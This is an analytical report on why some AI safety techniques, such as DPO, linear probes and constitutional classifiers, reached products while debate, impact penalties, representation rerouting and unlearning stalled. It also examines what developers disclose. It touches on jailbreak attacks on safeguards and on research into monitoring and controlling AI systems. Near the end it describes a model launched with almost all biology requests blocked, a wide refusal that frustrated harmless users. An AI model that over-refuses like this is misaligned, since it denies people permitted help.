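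No leading developer appears to have announced that it uses debate to train or run a public model. DeepSeek's proof checker has some of the same adversarial structure, but its models don't argue for opposing answers before a judge. Better models revived research on debate, but developers may have had little need for the method because automatic checks already supply rewards in mathematics and programming, where much recent progress has occurred.

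### Telling a revival from a rediscovery

An old idea and a new product can resemble each other by coincidence, so new work should be called a revival only if it uses the same mechanism as the old work and can be traced to it through a citation or people who worked on both. The same mechanism without a traceable link suggests an independent rediscovery. New work that only addresses the same problem is neither a revival nor a rediscovery.

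| Case | Same mechanism | Cites the older work | Shared authors | Frontier deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Yes, though newer versions aren't strictly linear | Yes | No | Yes | Revived |
| Side-effect avoidance in agents | No | Not in OpenAI's account | Not known | Not by an impact penalty | Same problem, new solution |
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes, Irving | None documented | Revived in research only |

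Comparing mechanisms is a better way to tell whether a technique has been revived than checking citations. Researchers sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy, and company announcements often leave out references, so the lack of any mention of impact measures by OpenAI doesn't prove that its staff had never read about them. OpenAI's monitor has no baseline and no measure of what the agent could still achieve.

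Probes are the clearest revival, but they had been out of use only in products. Researchers used them throughout the decade, and companies had not rejected them as a safeguard in 2016 because nobody had offered them as one. Their history shows that companies can turn an old research tool into a product when costs and threats change. It is weaker evidence that companies will reconsider a safety method they passed over.

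Impact measures test this view more directly. Their supporters could reasonably have said that the method would become useful once AI agents acted on real systems. Such agents now exist and have caused the expected kind of trouble, but the developers who have described their response chose permissions and monitors instead. Debate hasn't had an equivalent test. It would get one if developers wanted to train models on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically or judged by people unaided.

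## Whether techniques invented outside the leading companies are passed over

Debate and relative reachability began inside leading AI companies, but most of the other stalled techniques came from universities and small organisations. Perhaps the leading companies rarely use techniques they didn't invent. Pride could be one reason, but there are also practical ones.

### The case that origin matters

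A university group can show that a method works on a downloadable model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but usually only a company thinking of using the method can run the test that matters most, on a far larger model that also goes through months of other training. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists other things that outsiders lack: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data, and internal measurements of performance.

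A company's engineers also have good reason to trust their colleagues' results more than outsiders', because their colleagues used the company's own models and tests and can rerun an experiment on request.

Inventors on a company's staff can also keep improving a method whose early versions work badly. Anthropic's first classifier prototype was unusable because it refused too many ordinary requests. The company's researchers kept working until they had a version that rarely refused them, which they could confirm only because they had real traffic to run it on. The researchers who invented rerouting had two small open models and no customers. If they had worked at Anthropic, someone might have spent a year fixing rerouting instead of the classifier.

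The main counterargument is that companies have a strong incentive to adopt good ideas wherever they come from. A published method is free to use, and any company can benefit from one that works and is inexpensive to run. RLHF, for example, spread from OpenAI and DeepMind to their competitors within a few years.

### A study of 521 safety contributions

In 2026 a researcher tested a related claim made by the heads of some leading companies, that progress on safety requires access to the most capable models. The researcher used three annual reviews of technical safety research to collect 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored them from 1 to 4 for how much their main results depended on frontier models. A score of 1 means the result needed no experiments on AI models, 2 that weaker models were enough, 3 that stronger models helped but weaker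 ones had also shown the effect, and 4 that only a frontier model could have shown it. Forty-four contributions had too little evidence to score.

| Group | No frontier model needed (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model needed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 scored | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Highly cited | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| At least one author at a leading company | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
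| Other known affiliations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 results needed a frontier model. Nine came from company-affiliated papers, three from papers without a company affiliation, and one from a paper of unknown affiliation. The share of results that needed a frontier model was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, while none of the 43 theoretical papers scored above 2.

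Papers with an author at a leading company were more likely to be highly cited. They made up 36.3% of the 465 papers whose authors' employers were known, but 52.0% of the 98 highly cited ones, which had at least 45.8 citations a year. About 30% of company-affiliated papers were therefore highly cited, compared with 16% of the rest. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate collection of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six American universities in the comparison.

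The scores are rough. When the researcher scored ten papers by hand, the language model agreed on five and was one level off on the other five. All the disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, so they don't affect the finding that few results need a frontier model. In a sample of 100 scored again with instructions that favoured high scores, only 5% reached level 4.

Neither the citations nor the scores measure adoption. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including the fame of the company that published them, and a much-cited method may never reach a product. The 2.7% figure shows that outsiders can usually make a discovery without a frontier model, but they may still be unable to convince a company to use it, because the company needs to know whether the method still works on frontier models.

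### Direct preference optimisation, an outside technique that developers adopted

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed a simpler alternative to RLHF. All six researchers were at Stanford University, one of them also at the research institute CZ Biohub, and they tested the method on models with at most 6 billion parameters. The method has since become one of the standard ways to train language models.

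Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model that RLHF trains on people's comparisons. It starts from the equation for the policy that RLHF is aiming at, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. The language model can therefore train on the comparisons directly, by reducing

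L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Here y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the function that linear probes use to turn a score into a probability. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the loss for one pair of responses is as follows.

| Change from the reference copy | Implied chance that people prefer y_w | Loss | Size of the next push |
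|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| y_w twice as likely, y_l half as likely | 80% | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| y_w half as likely, y_l twice as likely | 20% | 1.61 | 0.8 |

Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes where the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single requests, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO also needs no new responses from the model during training and holds two models in memory, where RLHF usually holds four.

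Meta used DPO in Llama 3 in July 2024, fourteen months after the DPO paper came out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new comparisons from human annotators. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

Meta had to fix the method before using it. Both responses in a pair contain the same formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, so training with the loss pushed the probability of these tokens both up and down. Meta suspected that this made models repeat themselves at the end of a reply or stop abruptly. It left the formatting tokens out of the loss and added a small term to keep the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Outsiders have trouble doing this kind of late-stage work themselves.

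Amazon (2025) reports using both DPO and PPO in its Nova models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a smaller role for DPO. Meta found that fine-tuning and DPO could restrict what the model tried during later reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore moved DPO to the end of training and used it lightly, to fix occasional problems with response quality.

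Frontier developers may now be using DPO less. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) includes it in the outlines of Llama 3 and two open research models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but not in those of models from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Several developers of the 2026 models instead train a group of specialist models and then train one general model to match them. The outlines are short and could omit a minor step.

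Elsewhere the method is still common. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as one of the three main kinds of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes using it before reinforcement learning because it gives the model a good start at much lower cost. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, describes using it after reinforcement learning, first on a fixed set of responses and then on new ones generated by the model itself.

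### Origin and outcome for thirteen techniques

The table credits each of its thirteen techniques to the employers of the people who published its first worked-out version. "Leading company" means a developer of frontier models, so Gray Swan and Scale AI count as outside companies.

| Technique | Origin | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading companies** | | |
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Adopted |
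| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, 2022 | Adopted |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic, 2025 | Adopted |
| Relative reachability | DeepMind, 2018 | Stalled |
| Debate | OpenAI, 2018 | Stalled |
| Process reward models | DeepMind and OpenAI, 2022–2023 | Stalled; DeepSeek tried and dropped them |
| **Outside** | | |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford and CZ Biohub, 2023 | Adopted |
| Linear probes | University of Montreal, 2016 | Adopted |
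| Inverse reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley, 2000 | Stalled by name |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley, 2016 | Stalled |
| Attainable utility preservation | Oregon State and UC Berkeley, 2019 | Stalled |
| Representation rerouting | Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon and Center for AI Safety, 2024 | Stalled |
| Unlearning with RMU | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and universities, 2024 | Stalled |

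Developers adopted three of the six company techniques (50%) and two of the seven outside ones (29%). The gap is in the direction the origin explanation predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. Five techniques picked at random from these thirteen would include at least three from the company group 41% of the time.

The gap also depends on a few debatable classifications. Inverse reinforcement learning counts as adopted if RLHF is the same idea under another name, and process reward models count as adopted if DeepSeek's proof verifier is close enough to the original. Alain and Bengio invented linear probes as a research tool, but someone could credit Google, which turned them into a safeguard for Gemini. Someone might leave out the constitutional classifiers, because Anthropic built them for its own products and was always likely to use them.

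| Classification | Company techniques adopted | Outside techniques adopted |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Inverse reinforcement learning counts as adopted | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| The same, without constitutional classifiers | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Linear probes credited to Google | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| The same, and process reward models count as adopted | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

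Two defensible changes erase the companies' lead, and two others make their adoption rate more than four times the outsiders'. The sample is too small to settle the question. The percentages also don't measure a typical technique's chance of adoption, because several of the thirteen techniques were included as well-known examples of stalling.

### Why a larger sample might still mislead

Outsiders and companies work on different problems. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that, until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Outsiders who did work on it often chose problems that the companies didn't have, such as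 how a household robot could learn from its owner. A company selling a chatbot would have little use for that work even if its own researchers had done it.

People also change jobs, which makes a technique's origin hard to define, and debate is the best example. *AI safety via debate* (2018) called for tests in ordinary language with human judges as soon as possible. Geoffrey Irving, its first author, later moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, another of debate's three inventors, now runs Anthropic. At DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed a serious flaw in the theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The original version assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the new one needs only polynomial growth.

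Debate still has no documented frontier deployment, though few techniques have had better-placed supporters. Having an inventor inside a company may help a technique, but it isn't enough to get it deployed. Much of the recent work on debate comes from government institutes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

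The most serious problem is that companies tend to publish the techniques they use. Suppose a company and a university each try 20 ideas, and 5 of each group's ideas end up in products. The university publishes all 20, because its researchers are expected to publish. The company publishes its 5 successes and only 3 of its 15 failures. In the published record, 5 of the company's 8 ideas were adopted, compared with 5 of the university's 20, even though the two groups' ideas were adopted at the same rate.

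| | Ideas tried | Adopted | Published | Apparent adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Company | 20 | 5 | 8 | 63% |

The company's ideas look two and a half times as successful as the outside ones, although both did equally well. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings internal, so this distortion is probably growing. It could explain the whole gap between the two groups.

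### Closer comparisons

Cases where an inside and an outside technique competed for the same job avoid some of these problems. Researchers developed the two main impact measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, at about the same time, for the same purpose and with similar mathematics. All five inventors of relative reachability worked at DeepMind, while attainable utility preservation came from universities. Both stalled, though the university version has arguably lasted better, since Overman and Bayati built on it in 2026. Their method adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run, whereas Krakovna had to find a workable strength by trial and error.

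Meta's choice between DPO and PPO is more direct evidence, because Meta tested both at full scale. It was more familiar with PPO, an OpenAI method it had already used for Llama 2, but it chose DPO, which came from Stanford, because DPO needed less compute and worked better. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which other companies had invented, and also gave technical reasons for dropping them.

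Favouritism would be most likely where a company had a rival method of its own, and neither company did. Anthropic did have one when it chose its own classifiers over methods such as rerouting. It had good reasons for that choice, but it has published no test of the two on the same model, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected rerouting on its merits or never tested it.

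## Whether non-adoption can be established from what developers publish

It is also possible that Anthropic uses rerouting and hasn't said so. Every explanation of why a technique stalled assumes that it did. For most of the five techniques, the main evidence for this is that no developer has announced using them. The strength of that evidence depends on what developers normally announce.

### What each kind of document contains

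The table gives typical contents, though individual documents vary.

| Document | Training data | Rewards | Changes to weights | Runtime safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card for a closed model | General description | Aims, few methods | Little | Main types, often with test results |
| Technical report for an open-weight model | Amounts and mixture | Often a full section | Stages and algorithms | Little |
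| Safety framework | Little | Little | Goals, such as resisting jailbreaks | Types required at each level of danger |
| Developer's research post | Detail on one experiment | Detail on one experiment | Detail on one method | Detail on one safeguard |
| Industry report | Filtering as a general practice | Common methods | Common and experimental methods | Common types, with their weaknesses |

System cards have become the main public record for closed models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes that OpenAI's cards run to about 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. But the cards mostly report tests of the finished model, and readers can't tell from a good test result which method produced it.

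A safety framework is a company's policy on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires, among other things, that users be unable to get dangerous help from a model. Refusal training, rerouting and unlearning could all serve that goal, and the framework doesn't specify which to use.

Research posts give the most detail about any one method, but companies decide which to publish, and readers often can't tell whether the method reached a product.

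The Frontier Model Forum's report of June 2025 comes closest to a survey of what the companies do. It names the companies behind some methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and Google's ShieldGemma classifiers, and describes other methods as exploratory. But it covers methods "being employed or researched" by members, and for several, including data filtering and linear probes, it doesn't specify which members use them. Its summary gives unlearning as an example of a common type of mitigation, limiting what a model can do, while a later chapter calls unlearning exploratory. Both can be true because this type also includes data filtering, but someone who read only the summary could conclude that companies were using unlearning.

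The same report discusses linear probes as a way to detect misuse, about half a year before Google disclosed that it ran them on Gemini. During those months, anyone who required a named company and product as evidence of use would have classed probes as unused.

### How much developers disclose about alignment

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public papers, technical reports and system cards for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It covers ten questions about each family, including who chose the goals of alignment training, how many human comparisons the developer collected and how it used them. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (an account that meets the standards of open science).

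High-quality information about human feedback was available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT gave the number of raters (about 40), described where they lived and linked to their instructions. Chalkidis found nothing more about who the raters were from GPT-4 on. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it offered only a vague sentence about combining human and machine-written data. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons with its early research, and no other model family's developer has released any. By the time of Claude 4 and GPT-5, the developers no longer explained how they used human feedback or whether they still did.

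Chalkidis considers trade secrecy a possible reason but puts more weight on three others. Developers now write mostly about reasoning and agents, they may have nothing new to report about alignment, and they have replaced much of the human feedback with data from models. If developers had nothing new to report, they probably hadn't added rerouting or unlearning, so their silence is good evidence of non-adoption, but it is poor evidence if they were protecting secrets.

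The survey gives only indirect evidence about the five techniques because its questions are about goals and human feedback. One person assigned the grades, and the survey leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have made the clearest statements about process reward models.

Chalkidis left out Mistral, a French developer, because its documents barely discuss alignment. Yet one of them says in a single sentence that Mistral trained its Mixtral model with direct preference optimisation. One such sentence is enough to show that a developer used a technique, even if the rest of the document is uninformative. Showing that a developer did not use a technique requires either an equally direct statement or a document so thorough that leaving the technique out would be surprising.

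### An open-weight report and a system card

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the technical report for an open-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun. The model has 196 billion parameters, with 11 billion active per token, and StepFun reports results on par with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table compares the report with the May 2025 Claude 4 system card, using Chalkidis's findings for the card.

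| Item | Step 3.5 Flash | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of training | Reasoning, coding and tool use | Nothing new since Claude 3 |
| Training data | 17.2 trillion tokens, with sections on the mixture and on building the knowledge, code and mathematics data | No figure for the amount of human feedback |
| Rewards | Automatic checks and preference feedback, with a section on the reward system | Paid workers choose the outputs they prefer |
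| Changes to weights | Specialist models distilled into one general model, a named reinforcement learning algorithm and tests of its parts | No account of how training uses the workers' choices |
| Runtime safeguards | No section heading mentions them | Anthropic describes its classifiers in separate papers |

StepFun describes its method in enough detail for another laboratory to try it. For example, StepFun explains that its algorithm discards training samples that differ too much from what the current model would produce, whereas the usual approach gives them less weight. The Claude card contains no comparable detail. Later cards, including those for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, don't seem much more detailed.

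But most of the detail in StepFun's report is about making the model more capable. No heading in its table of contents mentions safety, refusals or harmful content. The report could still discuss them under another heading, but a developer writing this kind of report could easily leave out a safety technique it had used. An omission is therefore stronger evidence that a developer didn't use process reward models, which are meant to improve reasoning, than that it didn't use unlearning, which is meant to remove an ability.

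A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the level of detail matters. Suppose that each of five companies has a 20% chance of using a technique, and that a company using it would mention it 80% of the time in a detailed report but only 10% of the time in a thin system card.

| After silence in | Chance that a given company uses it | Chance that at least one of the five does |
|---|---|---|
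| No documents yet | 20% | 67% |
| Detailed reports | 5% | 22% |
| Thin system cards | 18% | 64% |

The last column assumes that the companies decide independently. Five cards with little detail barely change the odds that at least one company is using the technique, so they give almost no support to the claim that no leading developer does.

### Inactive research and absent deployment

Arb Research's yearly reviews track research programmes and list the inactive ones under "Graveyard". The 2023 review's main author, who signs as Gavin, complained that the field had no common knowledge of which ideas researchers had abandoned or renamed, or why.

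*Appendices to the live agendas* contains that year's Graveyard, which lists impact measures with an arrow pointing to a newer name, "power aversion". The same page gives the state of research on power aversion as unknown. The Graveyard also lists debate, with a note that it had taken on new names, and "provably beneficial" AI, Stuart Russell's name for the programme that includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

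Two of these entries were premature or misleading. The version of the 2025 review on the forum LessWrong, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), counts six new outputs on debate and five on assistance games, another name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The kinds of entries in the Graveyard have also changed. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), it lists mostly institutions and teams, including OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose work, according to one reply in the comments, continued elsewhere in the company. By 2025 the Graveyard had only two entries. Since 2024 the reviewers have separately listed agendas with no public output in the year under review, because a group can keep working without publishing.

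Even an accurate list of inactive research wouldn't show which techniques are unused. Unlearning had 18 outputs in the 2025 review, but that doesn't show that developers use it. Research can also fade because an idea has become ordinary, as happened with "oracle AI", the idea of a system that only answers questions. The 2023 Graveyard includes it, with a remark that almost everything about language models now falls under it.

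The reviews are best for finding new names and people to ask. In 2025, the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They warn on their *Methodology* page that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. The counts can also be wrong, as a commenter from AE Studio reported that the three outputs listed for the company's agenda had invented titles, apparently written by a language model.

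### A scale of evidence

These differences suggest five grades of evidence about whether a developer uses a technique.

| Grade | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Google on probes in Gemini | Use in the named product |
| Stated non-use | Moonshot AI on process reward models in Kimi k1.5 | Non-use in that model |
| Tried and dropped | DeepSeek on process reward models in R1 | Non-use in that model, with a reason |
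| Silence despite detailed disclosure | OpenAI on impact penalties, in its account of safeguards for long-running agents | Probable non-use in the system described |
| Silence without detailed disclosure | Anthropic on rerouting | Very little |

Each grade applies to one developer and one model at one time. Even a clear statement can soon go out of date. DeepSeek published its reasons for dropping process reward models, and less than a year later it was training models on a proof verifier's scores.

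Of the five techniques, process reward models have the strongest evidence of non-adoption, because one developer tried and dropped them and another stated that it did not use them. Both companies are Chinese, though. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the case for non-use still depends on their not having reported using such models.

The published evidence on unlearning falls between a statement of non-use and silence. The Frontier Model Forum has said that developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment, which comes close to saying that the industry does not use unlearning. But "more" allows for some use, and no individual company is accountable for the remark.

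The grade for inverse reinforcement learning depends on how the term is defined. If it includes learning a reward from comparisons, developers have said many times that they use it. If it covers only learning a reward from demonstrations, DeepSeek has ruled it out for R1's reasoning tasks by stating that it avoided learned reward models there. Meta's detailed account of Llama 3's training describes other methods and doesn't mention this one. Closed developers disclose too little for such an omission to mean much. No developer has stated whether it uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

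The only evidence that impact measures were not adopted is that developers' publications do not mention them. The most informative publication is OpenAI's account of its agents, which describes new training, a monitor and controls for users but does not mention a penalty for side effects. That account covers one model, which only OpenAI's staff could use. There is little evidence about other developers' agents.

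The evidence of non-adoption is weakest for representation rerouting. Closed developers rarely describe how they change a model's weights for safety, and open-weight developers mostly describe changes that improve skills. The Frontier Model Forum's report doesn't cover rerouting. No frontier deployment of rerouting is documented. The conclusion that no frontier developer uses it is a guess, though a reasonable one given how the method performed in later tests.

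### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to exaggerate

Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose how they train their models. Competitors could copy a method that works, and customers who learn that a developer has removed some virology knowledge from a model may choose a different one. Developers may also fear helping attackers. Someone who knows that a commercial model uses rerouting as a defence can practise attacks on the open models that Zou and colleagues released, then try the successful ones on the commercial model.

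These reasons apply to some techniques more than others. Anthropic published the designs of its classifiers and paid people to attack them, so it evidently thought outside testing was worth the risk. Safety methods are also good publicity, so companies have a reason to announce them that they don't have for most training tricks. Silence about a safety technique is therefore somewhat better evidence of non-use than silence about, say, the mixture of training data.

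The opposite risk is that a company advertises a method it has used only in a pilot. Anthropic's researchers accurately described their December 2025 trial of a new classifier design as a shadow deployment. The company could just as truthfully have announced that the system had run on customers' conversations, and many readers would have taken that to mean full deployment. A deployment may also be brief. Fable 5's original safeguard against requests for help building a rival model lasted two days, but someone relying on the launch documents would count it as in use. A statement of use is most informative if it includes the model, the dates and whether the system acted on its results. Mistakes in either direction would distort estimates of adoption lag.

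The simplest way to find out whether developers use a technique they haven't written about is to ask them. The Frontier Model Forum, which already gathers information about its members' practices, could ask every member whether it has never tried each technique, has tried it only in research, dropped it after using it in a product, or uses it now. Publishing only the totals would protect trade secrets and reveal little to attackers. If even one member reported using rerouting, the technique would no longer count as stalled.

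## What separates adopted techniques from stalled ones

For each of the five stalled techniques, at least one developer says it uses an alternative with a similar purpose. Because the two techniques in each pair have similar purposes, their other differences may explain why only one reached products.

### Five pairs

The table scores each pair on six features. A plus means the feature favours the adopted technique, a minus means it favours the stalled one, and a zero means the two are about even. A question mark means nobody has published enough to compare them. "Reversal" is how easily a developer can undo or adjust the technique.

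| Stalled / adopted | Fit with existing training | Cost | Usefulness | Measuring the safety gain | Reversal | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties / seeking permission | + | ? | + | + | 0 | ? |
| Rewards from conduct / from comparisons | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Process rewards / outcome rewards | + | + | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Rerouting / classifiers | + | − | + | 0 | + | ? |
| Unlearning / data filtering | + | − | + | − | − | ? |

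Some agents ask the user for permission before a consequential step, such as a purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers confirmations of this kind for an agent that operates websites and runs code. A developer can teach an agent to ask using ordinary examples of when to do so, whereas an impact penalty needs a baseline and an estimate of what the agent could still achieve. Confirming a step takes the user one click, but a penalty discourages large changes even when the user wants them. Testers can count how often the agent asks before a listed action, which is easier than working out what would have happened without the agent. Changing either behavior takes more training. Nobody has published the cost or performance of an impact penalty on a frontier model.

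Learning rewards from people's comparisons has two advantages over inferring them from demonstrations. The learner doesn't have to guess what else a person could have done, and raters spend less time comparing outputs than writing examples. The two methods don't differ on the other features. Both can make a model more useful, testers judge both largely by people's preferences, and a developer can undo either by retraining. Experiments that infer rewards from demonstrations have used language models with only a few billion parameters.

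Outcome rewards fit into training more easily and cost less than step scores, the stalled technique, because they need no step labels and no separate scoring model. Neither is clearly more useful, since step scores improved some small models and ruined others. The safety benefit of step scores is easier to measure because researchers can count faulty steps, while outcome rewards promise no particular safety gain. A developer can drop either reward from the next training run. This is the only pair of techniques with evidence at scale, which comes from DeepSeek's failed attempt to use step scores for R1.

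Classifiers don't change the main model's training and seem to cause fewer wrongful refusals, while rerouting takes slightly less compute to run. Researchers test both methods by attacking them. Classifiers are clearly easier to reverse. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. No published test of rerouting used a frontier model.

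Filtering extends the data cleaning that developers already do, while RMU, an unlearning method, needs its own training objective and has to be applied last. But RMU is cheaper, and a mistake in a filter can mean repeating pretraining. Filtering did less damage to models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Unlearning is easier to measure because researchers can test the same model before and after, while testing a filter properly takes a second model trained without it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained from scratch at Anthropic to test a filter for text about weapons of mass destruction. The filter cut above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved useful abilities. A developer can reverse unlearning by going back to a saved copy of the weights, but can't restore filtered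 knowledge without more training. Neither method has detailed public results from a frontier model.

### Three more adopted techniques

Three other adopted techniques have no obvious stalled counterpart, but they can still be checked for the same features. The oldest is RLHF, which trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback guided by written principles, a method developed at Anthropic. The model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to about ten principles. A model then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and these choices replace human labels for harm but not for helpfulness.

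OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies. OpenAI generates reasoning and answers with the policies in the prompt, then removes the policies and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers. It then applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policies.

| Feature | RLHF | AI feedback | Deliberative alignment |
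|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Poor at first: it needed raters, a reward model and new training code | Good: it reuses the steps of RLHF | Good: it uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Cost | Under 2% of GPT-3's training compute, plus months of work | Far fewer human labels | No human-written answers |
| Usefulness | Large gain, with losses on some tests | Fewer evasive answers | Fewer wrongful refusals |
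| Measuring the safety gain | Human ratings and standard tests | Human ratings | Jailbreak and refusal tests |
| Reversal | A new goal needs new human labels | Rewrite the principles and relabel by machine | Rewrite the policies and retrain |
| Scale | Worked at 175 billion parameters | Larger models were better at spotting harm | OpenAI used it for its o-series models |

### The feature that divides the groups best

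Fit with existing training favours the adopted technique in all five pairs, while usefulness favours it in three and ties in two. Cost and reversal each favour the adopted technique as often as the stalled one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little harm to general ability. The paper presents this as an argument for its own method, which adds machine-written documents to the pretraining data, and not as a finding about past adoptions.

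RLHF is an exception, because it fitted badly with what OpenAI was already doing when the company adopted it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, recalls in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI accepted the disruption because the product improved so much. A better rule would be that developers adopt a technique if it fits what they already do or improves the product enough to justify building something new.

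Rerouting is also a problem for this rule. It takes one short fine-tuning run, and it barely reduced the abilities of the models its inventors tested, so someone could reasonably call it a good fit. Its clearest weakness was that it failed under determined attack, but none of the six features measures whether a method works.

### The claim that companies adopt what improves the product

Leike suggests measuring an alignment tax, the performance a model loses to a safety technique, by the extra computing needed to recover that performance. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned rival, the tax is 100%. Leike thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

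*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some safety techniques make a system more capable, so companies have to adopt them to compete. Its main example is RLHF. Every major developer uses it, including some that the essay says hardly care about alignment.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance on other tasks. RLHF, which they used to train InstructGPT, lowered scores in translation and reading comprehension, but mixing some ordinary pretraining into the process recovered most of the loss. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one test.

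AI feedback also fits the claim. Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead. They were trying to make the model both safer and more useful.

But "alignment" covers both following instructions and refusing harmful ones, and RLHF's commercial value came mostly from the former. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests and called this perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. One reader of the LessWrong essay made the related objection that the model would probably become even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. Another pointed out that a technique can improve a product and still impose a tax if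 the company could have improved it more by spending the money elsewhere.

The essay's other main example, OpenAI's o1, is weaker. The essay cites it as evidence that rewarding each reasoning step improves both safety and ability. Three months later, OpenAI attributed o1's safety results to deliberative alignment. OpenAI calls that method partly process-based, but the process-based part OpenAI describes is fine-tuning on written reasoning, not a reward for each step.

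Fable 5 is the best counterexample. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with harmless questions. It also made the safety margin for cybersecurity much wider than in any earlier launch. In the month before release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Both restrictions made the model less useful to customers.

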